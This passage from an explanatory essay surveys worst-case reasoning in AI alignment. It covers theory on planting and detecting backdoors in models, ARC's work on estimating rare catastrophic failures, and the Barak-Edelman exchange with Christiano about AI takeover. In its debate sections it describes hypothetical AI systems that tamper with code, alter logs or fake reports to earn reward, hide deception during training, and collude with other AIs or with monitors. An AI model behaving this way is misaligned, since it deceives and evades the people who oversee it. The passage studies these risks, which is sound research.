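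Shah replied that this takes judgement he couldn't reproduce. Ben Pace, who rated the post very highly, also thought it was a matter of judgement whether a story is plausible or an algorithm is precise enough. *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective* similarly criticises both the post and the vault report for describing the basic research loop without enough detail about its steps. Two experienced researchers could therefore use the method on the same algorithm and reach different verdicts, with no agreed way to resolve the disagreement.

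### How normal would egregious misalignment be?

Christiano originally called egregious misalignment "an extreme and somewhat strange failure mode", and some readers objected that this made the danger sound too unusual. One commenter found such misalignment entirely natural, because an AI with almost any goal would benefit from gaining resources and avoiding interference. Another, who also worked on alignment, called it the default result of optimising for almost anything. This commenter worried that newcomers would think only some unusual extra code could cause it, when nobody yet knew how to write code that would prevent it.

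Christiano changed the wording but still thought it was accurate. He compared the problem to opening a malicious compressed file that makes a computer record every keystroke and send it to a stranger. This may happen by default, but it is so different from what the user wants that careful programmers should be able to prevent it in every case. He also said he spent much of his time telling machine learning researchers to worry more, and that they rejected even weaker versions of his critics' arguments.

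A third commenter pointed out that most possible bridge designs would collapse at once, yet the bridges engineers build almost never do. Someone replied that engineers know how to design stable bridges, but nobody could yet do the same for advanced AI.

Christiano and his critics disagreed less about the method than about what would happen without it. He thought that better alignment theory might remove 25 to 50 percent of the total risk, but most of his optimism came from thinking it much more likely than his critics did that improvised methods would work until early AI systems had completely changed the situation. In a 2021 conversation with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, he defended comparing a misaligned AI to a bad employee, and suggested that some other alignment researchers would disagree. He still thought the outcome could be terrible. If many AI systems wanted paperclips and were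 far more competent than people, any compromise between paperclips and human flourishing might end up almost entirely paperclips.

### Shlegeris's reasons for worst-case thinking

In December 2021, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, argued that people who assume the worst often confuse several different reasons for doing so:

- An intelligent opponent is searching for weaknesses.
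- Most of the possible outcomes are bad, even though nobody is trying to bring them about.
- A solution that works under pessimistic assumptions will also work in easier situations.
- Work may make the most difference in situations that are worse than expected.
- Many failures are each unlikely, but together they are worth preventing.
- People usually plan too optimistically.

Shlegeris had recently caught himself confusing the first two. If ten people check the plans of a misaligned AI, the AI will look for a harmful plan that they all miss, so a single gap may be fatal. Training doesn't search for dangerous networks in this way, so the risk depends on how common they are among the networks it might find. If half of those are safe, the chance of getting a safe one is about half.

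The fourth reason depends on how likely success already is. Suppose the chance of success, p, follows an S-shaped logistic curve as alignment research progresses. The slope is then proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50 percent but only about 0.01 when p is 1 or 99 percent, so a little progress raises p about 25 times as much in the first case. Someone who is fairly confident of success should therefore prepare for situations worse than expected, while someone who expects failure should focus on situations better than expected.

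Christiano's method fits the third reason best. Shlegeris compared it to cryptographers' assumption that an eavesdropper reads every message. Cryptographers know this is usually false, but a system that is secure under this assumption is also secure in easier cases. If they find that no system can be secure under it, they at least learn what other protection they need. A failure story in Christiano's sense therefore has to be plausible but need not be likely, and one such story is enough for his method to reject an algorithm that would almost certainly have been safe.

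Steinhardt, whose doctoral thesis was about worst-case assumptions, was more sceptical in his response to Shlegeris. He expected most such assumptions to make alignment problems impossible to solve, and thought that assumptions based on experiments might remain valid up to human-level AI. He described an earlier method of his that made a few statistical assumptions and allowed for the worst case in everything else. Those assumptions were unrealistic, so the method was too brittle to use.

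Another participant replied that whether the worst case is hopeless depends on the goal. No algorithm can always predict well in the worst case, but an algorithm can have low regret, as in Christiano's reputation theorem. The participant hoped that building a robot that doesn't deliberately murder its owner might be a similarly reasonable goal, though nobody yet knew whether it was feasible.

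## Hidden backdoors and rare catastrophes as mathematical problems

Most of Christiano's failure stories have no exact definition, but one kind has a close counterpart in computer security, the model with a backdoor. In this failure, which Steinhardt discussed and alignment researchers call deceptive alignment, a model behaves well only until its developers deploy it. Like a model with a backdoor, it behaves normally on almost every input.

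In *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, ARC compared a deceptive model to a backdoored one. The trustworthy model corresponds to the original model, and any clue that training is over corresponds to the trigger. Nobody plants deceptive alignment on purpose, so the training process itself plays the role of the attacker. ARC acknowledged that an attacker without limits always wins, but that any particular limit may be unrealistic.

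### Backdoors that no inspection can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) found two ways for an outside company hired to train a customer's classifier to hide a backdoor in it.

The first uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. If the model's input contains a valid signature, the model gives a different answer. The company can slightly alter any input so that it contains one. A customer who can only run the model has no practical way to find an input that sets off the backdoor, because that would require forging a signature.

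A customer who reads the model's code might notice the signature check. The second method hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data. It works only for certain algorithms that learn from randomly generated features. The company runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish the result from an honestly trained model.

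These results apply to a defender who inspects the model without a particular input to examine. But Goldwasser and colleagues showed that averaging a model's answers over small random changes to the input can neutralise a backdoor without the defender having to find it, as long as the model satisfies a smoothness condition.

In 2024, Goldwasser, Vinod Vaikuntanathan, Jonathan Shafer and Neekon Vafa went further in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. The simplest example is a function that should be exactly linear, so that f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for any r. To answer a suspicious input x, the defender picks r at random, runs the model on x + r and r instead, and subtracts the second output from the first. Each of these inputs is random, so if the model is wrong on 1 percent of inputs, the defender's answer is wrong at most 2 percent of the time, even when x is a trigger. The paper gives defences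 for functions that are almost linear or almost polynomial, and for one further class it constructs an entire clean model. Nobody has shown that large language models belong to any of these classes.

### The backdoor game

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, asked when a defender can recognise a trigger as it arrives. The conference version appeared in 2025 at Innovations in Theoretical Computer Science. They defined the problem as a game about functions that answer 0 or 1:

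1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from some fixed class.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives f with a random input or f* with x*. The defender can read the function's full description and must say which pair it is.

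The random trigger in step 2 makes defence possible. Suppose each function in the class is a lock that outputs 1 for a single code of 20 binary digits and 0 for the other million or so. The attacker starts with a lock whose code is a. The trigger is then drawn at random, so it is almost certainly not a, and the original lock stays shut for it. The backdoored lock must behave differently on the trigger, so it has to be the lock whose code is the trigger. The defender can therefore raise the alarm whenever the lock opens for the trigger, and will be wrong about once in a million games.

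If the attacker sees the trigger before choosing the original lock, they can make the trigger that lock's code and choose a random other lock as the backdoored one. The backdoored lock then stays shut on the trigger, as an ordinary lock does on a random input, so the defender can only guess. The attacker would do at least as well if they could choose the trigger. Any two functions that agree almost everywhere would then work, and nothing would distinguish the original from the backdoored one.

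### Detection and the VC dimension

How well the defender can do depends on how flexible the class of functions is. The standard measure of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of points that the functions can label in every possible way. The locks have VC dimension 1, because some lock opens for any given code but no lock opens for two. Straight lines that divide a plane into a 0 side and a 1 side have VC dimension 3, because they can label the three corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but no set of four points in all sixteen. For neural networks, the VC dimension is roughly comparable to the number of parameters.

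Christiano and colleagues proved that if the VC dimension is d and computing time is unlimited, the best defender's chance of losing grows in proportion to dε until it reaches one-half, the chance of losing by guessing. The defender can therefore detect a backdoor reliably exactly when ε is much smaller than 1/d.

The attacker's side of the proof uses a set of d points that the class can label in every way. Suppose d is 100 and each point is equally likely. The attacker labels the points at random and then flips the label of the trigger, which changes the function on 1 percent of inputs. The result is still a random labelling, so it gives the defender no information. For smaller ε, the attacker makes most of the points rarer and succeeds only if the trigger is one of the rare ones.

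The defender's strategy is to work out what the original function would have answered:

1. Run the given function on a batch of about 1/(5ε) random inputs and record its answers.
2. Use these examples to predict the answer on the suspicious input. A classical algorithm does this with an error rate of at most d divided by the batch size.
3. Repeat with fresh batches and take a majority vote.
4. Raise the alarm if the vote disagrees with the function's actual answer.

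With d = 100 and ε equal to one in a million, each batch has about 200,000 inputs. At least four batches in five contain no input on which f and f* disagree, so most votes depend only on the original function. The defender loses about 0.15 percent of games.

Rarity therefore makes this defender's task easier, although it made poisoned examples harder to find by searching training data. A function from a limited class that changes its answer on very few inputs has to be unusual, and relearning it from samples tends to produce a more ordinary function without those changes.

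Ordinary training would probably catch and correct a deceptive model that misbehaved on more than about 1/d of inputs. The remaining cases are those where detection is possible in principle, which seems encouraging for deceptive alignment. But ARC doubted that the voting strategy would carry over to deceptive models, because it relies on the trigger being random, while a deceptive model would choose when to misbehave by careful reasoning. Training new models on samples could also produce the same deception again.

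### Efficient defence, efficient learning and obfuscation

The voting strategy can also take exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues considered defenders limited to polynomial time. Such a defender can succeed if the class is efficiently PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable, which means that an efficient algorithm can learn any function in the class from random examples, to any desired accuracy and with high probability. The defender can use that algorithm to make the predictions.

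Efficient defendability does not imply efficient learnability, at least in a theoretical model where every program can consult the same table of random answers. A class of random functions built from this table is too irregular to learn, but any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no valid backdoor to choose. Christiano and colleagues extended this result to a class where backdoors exist but are written openly in the function's description. They conjectured that a similar separation holds if some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, which is a standard cryptographic assumption. They had no natural example of a class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable.

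They did find a natural class, decision trees, for which defence is much faster than learning. A decision tree checks one binary digit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf that holds the answer. If inputs are uniformly random, the defender only has to count the checks made on an input and flag it if there are too many.

Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the alarm sounds when a tree reads more than 20 digits of an input. A random input reaches any particular leaf beyond that depth with probability at most 1/2²¹, so it sets off a false alarm less than once in 2,000 times. If f and f* both read at most 20 digits of the trigger, they would also disagree on every input that shares those 40 or fewer digits, which is at least one input in 2⁴⁰. So if ε is less than 1/2⁴⁰, about one in a trillion, at least one of the trees must read more than 20 digits of the trigger. Because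 the trigger is random, the original tree almost never does, so the backdoored tree almost always does.

This defence examines how the function reaches its answer without running it on other inputs. Christiano and colleagues call such defences mechanistic, and thought they might work better against deceptive alignment because a defender might be able to spot the part of a model that detects whether the model is in training. But they had few examples, and Thomas Read found an obstacle. He constructed a logical formula with a backdoor on a single input, in which every gate still receives every combination of inputs at least one-eighth of the time. Checking gates one at a time therefore reveals nothing unusual, just as checking points one at a time misses a cluster of outliers.

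Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for sufficiently rich classes. The proof uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a way to rewrite a program so that no efficient observer can tell which of two equivalent programs the result came from. Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed in 2021 how to build such obfuscation from well-studied assumptions.

The original function in this proof is an obfuscated program that uses a secret key to compute a random-looking bit for each input. To insert the backdoor, the attacker replaces the key with a "punctured" one that works on every input except the trigger, writes the wrong bit for the trigger directly into the program, and obfuscates it again. The punctured key gives no usable information about the right bit, so an efficient defender can do only negligibly better than guessing. But because the two programs differ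 on just one input, the VC theorem implies that a defender with unlimited time would almost always win.

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything so precise, but trained networks are already very hard to interpret, so ARC took seriously the possibility of a less exact kind of obfuscation. It also noted that a defender who had the original secret key could easily compute the right bit and catch the backdoor. For a neural network, the equivalent of the key might be a record of its training.

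### The matching sampling principle

ARC is currently studying how often a model would fail catastrophically. Suppose a developer has a detector that returns 1 for a catastrophic output and 0 for any other. The detector's average value over all likely inputs is the probability of catastrophe, and the developer could train the model to reduce it. The usual way to estimate this average is to run the model on random inputs, but that doesn't help if failures are too rare to appear in the sample.

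In *Competing with sampling* (2025), ARC gave an example of how knowing a model's structure could help. Suppose the detector returns 1 only if three conditions all hold, and analysis shows that they are independent. If each holds on one input in a million, the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Random sampling would need about 10¹⁸ inputs to estimate this probability, but estimating the probability of each condition separately takes about three million in total.

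ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that such knowledge always allows an estimate at least as good as sampling. For every architecture there should be an estimator, and for every setting of the model's parameters a short explanation of their structure. Given both the parameters and the explanation, the estimator should meet three conditions:

- It takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the model on 1/ε² random inputs.
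- Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the model's output, the error expected from averaging that many samples.
- It is mechanistic, meaning that it deduces the answer from the model's structure and never assumes that untested inputs resemble tested ones.

The explanation may be as long as the model and incomprehensible to people, since only the estimator uses it. Under the requirements so far, the explanation could simply contain the answer. ARC therefore gives the model a second input, called the context, and requires accurate estimates on average over random contexts. There are too many contexts for a short explanation to list the answer for each one.

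ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so the principle isn't yet a precise mathematical statement. ARC illustrates the idea with a model that takes n-bit inputs and outputs 1 on all hundred inputs tested. An estimator based on sampling would estimate the model's average output as 1. A mechanistic estimator that started from an estimate of 0, and had no explanation for the pattern, would give 100/2ⁿ, because it accounts only for the hundred inputs tested. If the model always outputs 1, ARC expects there to be a short explanation of why.

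The 2025 statement covers every setting of the parameters, including the worst, and averages only over contexts. A later overview, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, states the principle for the average case, requiring the estimator to match sampling over random instances of an architecture. This is weaker than Christiano's earlier demand for an algorithm that works in every plausible situation. It also leaves open whether an estimator would work on a network that training or an attacker has made unusual.

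### The result for random networks

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) proved an average-case result for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Each layer of these simple neural networks multiplies its input by a table of weights and then applies a fixed function to every number in the result. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

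One can calculate the average output of a single ReLU without sampling. If its input is Gaussian with mean zero and variance one, the average is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating this to within about 0.01 by sampling would take around 3,400 inputs. The calculation is harder for a whole network because neurons in later layers receive inputs that are correlated and only approximately Gaussian.

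Wu and colleagues handle this with cumulants, numbers that summarise a distribution. The first cumulants are the means, the second are the variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure departures from a Gaussian. The algorithm starts with the cumulants of the network's input and calculates each layer's cumulants from the previous layer's. Tracking higher cumulants takes longer but is more accurate. If the network has n neurons per layer and the algorithm tracks cumulants up to the Kth, the squared error is of order 1/nᴷ.

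For a fixed number of layers and small enough ε, the algorithm takes about n/ε² operations to reach a typical error of ε, while sampling takes n²/ε², so the algorithm is faster by a factor of n, up to a constant. The theorem averages over networks with random Gaussian weights and assumes that the fixed functions are polynomials, but the experiments mostly used ReLU.

In networks with 256 neurons per layer and two hidden layers, the best versions needed about a thousandth as much arithmetic as sampling. With four hidden layers, they needed between a tenth and a hundredth as much. With eight, they did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. The programs also often took longer to run than sampling, because ARC hadn't optimised them for real hardware.

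The results for rare events matter more for safety. Wu and colleagues estimated how often an output would exceed a threshold, using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples. With the same amount of computation, sampling is worse than guessing zero for events rarer than one in 5,695. Their mechanistic estimate had a relative error below 30 percent for events 100 times rarer, or about one in 570,000.

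They also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a larger random one. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. The eventual aim is to train a model to avoid a danger that never appears in its training samples, in case that danger later becomes more common.

*Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. Every network starts out random, so the missing step is to keep the estimate accurate as training changes the weights. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the current algorithm would leave them out.

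ARC had also hoped to prove a stronger conjecture, that mechanistic estimators can always beat sampling by at least a logarithmic factor. The squared error of sampling falls as 1/N after N samples, so its total over all N grows without limit, like the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always has a finite total. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) found such estimators for several problems, including estimating the share of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula. But they also reported a counterexample to the general conjecture, which an internal OpenAI model found and proved during a collaboration between ARC and OpenAI. The original principle, which requires only that estimators match sampling, remains open.

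### Obfuscation and the record of training

Obfuscation also makes failure rates harder to estimate. If an attacker could completely obfuscate a network's weights, no efficient estimator could extract more information from them than from running the network. Estimating the rate of rare failures would then be as hard as it is by sampling.

In its overview, ARC proposes to get around this by running a second algorithm during training, which records the structure added to the weights in the explanation that the estimator will use. If the model learns a scientific fact unknown to people and could use it in a harmful plan, the explanation should contain that fact too. Under ARC's "train and explain" version of the principle, every training algorithm has an explaining algorithm with a similar running time that can produce a good enough explanation. Training would then take about twice as much computation,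 which ARC considers a small increase for avoiding catastrophe.

The secret-key example shows that information about how someone built a program can make an otherwise impossible detection task easy. It doesn't show that a record of ordinary training contains equally useful information, or that an algorithm could extract it. The approach also gives less protection to a customer who buys a finished model. In Goldwasser and colleagues' second construction, the company uses the correct algorithm and data, so the customer would need to know how the company generated its random numbers.

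ARC also proposes using the record of training to link the worst case to the average case. An unusual network may be a typical member of a more structured family. For example, the rules of a few board games, a training algorithm and a random seed are enough to specify AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system. If the explanation identified the right family, the estimator could treat the network's remaining details as random, just as robust statistics relies on the regularity of the genuine data. But ARC doesn't yet know what form such explanations should take.

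### The undeveloped parts

ARC's overview, in which one of its researchers speaks only for himself, calls many of the ideas about identifying structure "half-baked" because ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example. It says continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag". ARC has also spent little time on real-world inputs, which don't follow a known formula as Gaussian noise does. The researcher considers the question of what to align a model to the most neglected part, since the method needs a mathematical function that scores outcomes.

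Another part, mechanistic anomaly detection, would identify cases where a model's output looks good for the wrong reason, such as the false camera image in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Nobody has yet stated this as a well-defined conjecture, and he can't say how it would work. ARC has mostly set it aside. In *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* (2025), Hilton had already recommended a series of critical essays by David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, to readers who wanted to understand the objections.

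Other groups have become less ambitious about understanding whole networks. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described its shift to more immediately useful work in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), and Anthropic's team reported a similar change in Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026).

Christiano, who had left ARC to work on AI safety for the US government, returned as its executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he described the programme as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second, which he gives less than even odds, is that finding an explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon. He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks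 there is a significant chance that ARC will know within six to twelve months.

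## How the two kinds of work were received, and the explanations offered

Steinhardt and Christiano brought worst-case thinking to both fields, and the two receptions differed less than they first seem to. Theorists welcomed the algorithms for corrupted data, but engineers seem to have made little use of them. Many AI researchers thought alignment could wait, though most didn't deny that advanced AI might be dangerous.

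### Who adopted robust statistics

The 2016 algorithms became a standard topic in theoretical computer science within a few years. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) held a tutorial on them, *Recent Advances in High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, in 2020. Communications of the ACM published an account of the algorithms in 2021 as a research highlight for computer scientists in every area. In his introduction, Steinhardt pointed readers to courses, lecture notes and a doctoral thesis on the subject. He also noted that later researchers had used the filter more widely than the separation oracle. Diakonikolas and Kane published a textbook, *Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, in 2023.

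The ICML tutorial's stated goal was to introduce the machine learning community to these ideas. That suggests many machine learning researchers still didn't know them four years after the first papers.

Evidence of use outside research is scarce. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed people at 28 organisations about attacks on their machine learning systems. They worried most about data poisoning, yet 25 of the 28 organisations said they lacked the right tools to protect their systems. By then the filter was four years old and Sever was two. But the interviews covered many kinds of attack, and outlier removal would help with only some of them.

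The backdoor defences of Tran and colleagues and of Hayase and colleagues brought robust statistics closest to practice, but both groups tested their methods on research datasets. Praise for the field's algorithms therefore came mainly from theorists, who valued them for solving an old problem. That praise is little evidence of whether engineers want worst-case guarantees.

### What AI researchers think of the danger

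The best evidence about how alignment work was received comes from surveys by AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI. In 2016, its researchers and several academics contacted everyone who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences the year before. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) reported the 352 replies in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* The 2023 survey covered six publication venues and drew 2,778 replies, which Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

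Both surveys asked how likely it was that the long-run effect of human-level AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". They also presented an argument by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Russell points out that a system optimising an incomplete objective will often push whatever is left out to an extreme value, and people may care a great deal about it.

| | 2016 | 2023 |
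|---|---|---|
| Replies | 352 | 2,778 |
| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% |
| Consider Russell's problem very important or among the most important in the field | 39% | 54% |
| Want society to give AI safety research a higher priority | 48% | 70% |

A further 31 percent of the 2016 respondents called Russell's problem moderately important, so 70 percent thought it mattered. But 63 percent said it was less valuable to work on at the time than other problems in AI. Their main doubt seems to have been about timing or tractability. Respondents in 2023 still didn't generally consider it more valuable to work on than other problems.

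Only about a fifth of the people contacted in 2016 replied, and a smaller share did in 2023, so people interested in the subject may be over-represented. The two samples also came from different sets of venues, which makes the increases less certain. Still, researchers who dismissed the danger would not give a median estimate of 5 percent for an outcome as bad as extinction.

Two smaller studies looked at how researchers respond to the arguments. In 2022, Vael Gates and Collin Burns showed 28 machine learning researchers introductory material on AI safety. The researchers preferred technical pieces by people in their own field. They rated Steinhardt's *More Is Different for AI* highest overall and liked work by Ajeya Cotra and the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith least. Steinhardt's series defends the use of thought experiments, so these readers didn't object to philosophical reasoning when it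 came with examples from machine learning.

Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found that 78 percent thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that an AI with almost any goal would benefit from gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. The least worried experts were the least familiar with such ideas. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to seek them out.

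These surveys measured belief in a danger, and none asked about worst-case reasoning. They are therefore compatible with Steinhardt's guess that the median machine learning researcher had about 0 percent sympathy for the philosophy approach, which is a way of thinking. The clearest evidence about the method comes from theorists who use worst-case analysis in their own work.

### Barak and Edelman's objection

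Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist at Harvard, had studied the planted clique problem and the limits of program obfuscation, so he was well prepared to appreciate an argument about the worst case. In November 2022, he and Ben Edelman, then a doctoral student at Harvard, published an essay against the view that AI is likely to escape human control.

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, Barak and Edelman expected AI to surpass people at software engineering, hacking and much of science. Their argument depends on distinguishing short-term goals from long-term ones. A goal is short-term if people can judge the result on its own merits, as with a bridge design or a computer program. It is long-term if nobody can assess the strategy with confidence until someone has carried it out, as with running a company for a decade or taking over the world.

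They argued that humanity would lose control only if two hypotheses were both true:

1. Someone builds a powerful AI that has long-term goals.
2. In several key domains, only AIs with long-term goals are powerful.

The second is necessary because a misaligned AI would face people with powerful short-term AI of their own. Barak and Edelman suggested imagining two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers, and one run entirely by AI. If the AI-run firm has no great advantage, a hostile AI with long-term plans would have no great advantage over humanity either.

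They had several reasons to doubt that it would. One was that intelligence helps less as the future becomes harder to predict. A detailed weather model easily beats a simple rule over three days, but over three months neither does much better than the seasonal average. They also cited Swedish army test scores. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average, while chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored 0.85 above. If processing information quickly were the key to long-term strategy, they would have expected the executives to score higher.

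Another reason is that long-term objectives are hard to train on. In reinforcement learning, a system may receive its reward only after a long series of actions. If each action has a 5 percent chance of leading to a dead end, 95 percent of attempts get through one action but only about 0.6 percent get through a hundred, so the system rarely receives a reward to learn from. Barak and Edelman therefore expected developers to train powerful systems mostly on short-term objectives.

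They also doubted that long-term goals would reliably emerge from such training. A language model learns to predict one word at a time. If it instead optimized its total score over a long text, it could write "blah" over and over. The first few repetitions would score badly, but after ten or so, each new "blah" would be easy to predict and score almost perfectly. GPT-3 didn't do this, because its training rewarded each prediction separately and used text that people had written.

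They drew a lesson from this for safety research. Societies restrain dangerous people by preventing crime, deterring it and teaching good values. Barak and Edelman thought AI safety researchers had concentrated on values because they assumed a superintelligent AI would defeat prevention and deterrence. Short-term AI might instead help people write software with proofs of its security, which would also protect them against human attackers.

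One reader pointed out that a hostile AI needs only one long-term strategy that works, so a general tendency towards diminishing returns can't rule out a disaster. This is a worst-case objection to an argument about what usually happens. Barak and Edelman had described their claims as more likely than not to be true, rather than proved.

### Christiano's reply

Christiano agreed with much of the essay. He thought that AI's greatest advantage would probably lie in short, well-defined tasks, and that deliberately focusing on such tasks could considerably delay the point at which alignment failures became fatal. He also agreed that AI probably would not take over the world. But he put the chance of a takeover at roughly 10 to 20 percent, and still considered it the largest single risk to humanity's survival.

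His main disagreement was about the second hypothesis. Barak and Edelman had assumed that developers would build AI with long-term goals only if they wanted long-term planning. Christiano described how a company that wanted only good software might end up with such an AI by accident:

1. The company runs the AI's code and rewards the AI when the first hour of results looks good.
2. This rewards good code, but it also rewards code that hides faults, alters logs or fakes user reports.
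3. Weeks later, the company discovers some of the tampering and trains the AI to avoid it.
4. The AI may learn never to tamper. Or it may learn to tamper only in ways that nobody will ever discover.

In the second case, the AI cares about what people will find out in the distant future, although the company never asked it to plan more than an hour ahead. Christiano compared this to overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of its training examples instead of the general rule. He guessed a 40 percent chance of significant problems with tampering if developers kept using roughly the methods of 2022.

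Deceptive alignment could have the same result, because an AI with almost any long-term goal would perform well in training so that its developers wouldn't change that goal. Christiano estimated a 25 percent chance that this would become a serious problem soon enough to matter and that simple fixes would not solve it.

He also thought Barak and Edelman underestimated how hard prevention and deterrence are. If people depend on AI to restrain other AI, and alignment problems are widespread, the defending AIs may join the attacking ones.

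Edelman replied that the tampering story requires companies to ignore a problem that hurts them. Polluters don't bear most of the harm from climate change, but a misaligned AI would hurt the company that has it, much as a dishonest employee or shoddy accounts would, and companies take costly measures against those problems. Another participant answered that training could make the visible fraud disappear without removing its cause. Each company would have good reason to settle for that, much as individual patients and doctors have reason to overuse antibiotics. Christiano similarly thought that training could easily remove the visible signs of any problem common enough to affect profits.

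Edelman called the deceptive alignment story speculative but plausible. He argued that deception would have to happen almost every time for the second hypothesis to be true, because one powerful AI without long-term goals would refute it. Christiano agreed that inconsistent deception would be a much better situation. But developers keep the systems that seem to work best, so they might still select the deceptive ones without being able to tell them from the others.

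Edelman also conceded that the evidence about chief executives might be the weakest part of the essay, and that its argument should lower some people's estimates of the risk rather than rule out catastrophe. He added that working out how to handle worst-case scenarios "is very productive".

The exchange was therefore about whether enough of the AI systems on the human side would be trustworthy, and it shows no objection to worst-case analysis itself. Edelman asked whether Christiano was assuming that the defending systems had long-term goals that would make them cooperate against people. If the systems' faults are unrelated, they resemble a dataset that is mostly uncorrupted, but if the same training method gives them all the same hidden goal, people have no trustworthy systems to rely on.

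### Barak's position since 2025

Barak now divides his time between Harvard and OpenAI's alignment team. His recent essays are stricter about hostile inputs than about hostile models.

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, posted on his blog Windows on Theory in January 2025, he argued that an AI should obey a detailed specification even when an adversary supplies part of its input. For high-stakes uses, he wanted developers to be able to reach whatever reliability they need by spending more on safety. He compared this to commercial aviation, where about one flight in 16 million has a fatal accident. Nobody yet knew how to make AI that reliable, and he counted this among the research problems that excited him most.

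But in the same essay, Barak doubted that safety methods that show no sign of success on current models would work on later ones. He expected future systems to be largely scaled-up versions of existing ones, so experience with today's models should carry over. He also thought that understanding how a model works internally was neither sufficient nor necessary for alignment, because the algorithms inside it are probably messy. This view conflicts with ARC's programme, which depends on finding explanations of a model's structure.

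His preference for detecting misuse over refusing requests shows how he applies adversarial thinking. If a model's only defence is refusal, an attacker can keep trying until one request succeeds, but if the company also watches for suspicious requests, every attempt risks detection. If each request has an independent 10 percent chance of being detected, an attacker who makes 30 has about a 4 percent chance of escaping detection.

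In September 2025, Barak published *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, a response to the book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. He criticised the book for dividing AI history into the periods before and after superintelligence. He called this view "anti empirical" because it meant that no success with current models could count as evidence about later ones. He expected capabilities to grow continuously, with many smaller accidents before any that could threaten humanity. He thought it very unlikely that an AI would hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else.

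One critic replied that gradual progress doesn't close the gap between failures that people can learn from and failures that kill them. In the discussion, Barak argued that a tendency to act covertly should change gradually from one generation of models to the next, so people would see it well before a catastrophe. Another critic responded that people might not see it if scheming AIs could reliably hide once they passed some level of ability, but could take over only at a much higher level. Researchers could then study only the schemers below the first level, which might differ from the dangerous ones in the ways that matter.

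In March 2026, he wrote in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* that models were becoming better aligned as they became more capable, but not fast enough for the growing stakes. He had seen no very significant scheming or collusion, so developers could use models to monitor other models. He considered this perhaps the most important good news about AI safety so far.

In July 2026, in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, he named this assumption "bounded misalignment". It holds that a model may cheat at its task, misunderstand it or break rules to finish it, but doesn't secretly pursue an unrelated goal. Under this assumption, a model that does the work and a model that checks it won't conspire, because they have different instructions. Adding monitors helps only if they don't collude. If three monitors each miss a fifth of the failures and their mistakes are independent,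 only 0.8 percent of failures get past all three.

Bounded misalignment works like a threat model, because it limits what the adversary can do and so makes a defence possible. Barak admitted that he had not defined it precisely or justified the claim that current models satisfy it, and that it might not hold for more capable ones. He also acknowledged that models had become able to carry out long plans, citing an OpenAI model that refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry and whose reasoning took 125 pages to summarise. A mathematical result is still a short-term goal by the 2022 definition, since mathematicians can check it on its own merits, but this one required much more sustained planning than the systems of 2022 could manage.

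### Aaronson's "Reform" alignment

Scott Aaronson, a specialist in quantum computing at the University of Texas at Austin, had known Christiano since about 2010. Christiano took Aaronson's course on quantum complexity theory at MIT, and a project for the course became their joint paper on unforgeable quantum money. Aaronson had followed the debate about AI risk since the mid-2000s but stayed out of it until 2022, when OpenAI invited him to spend a year on the theory of AI safety.

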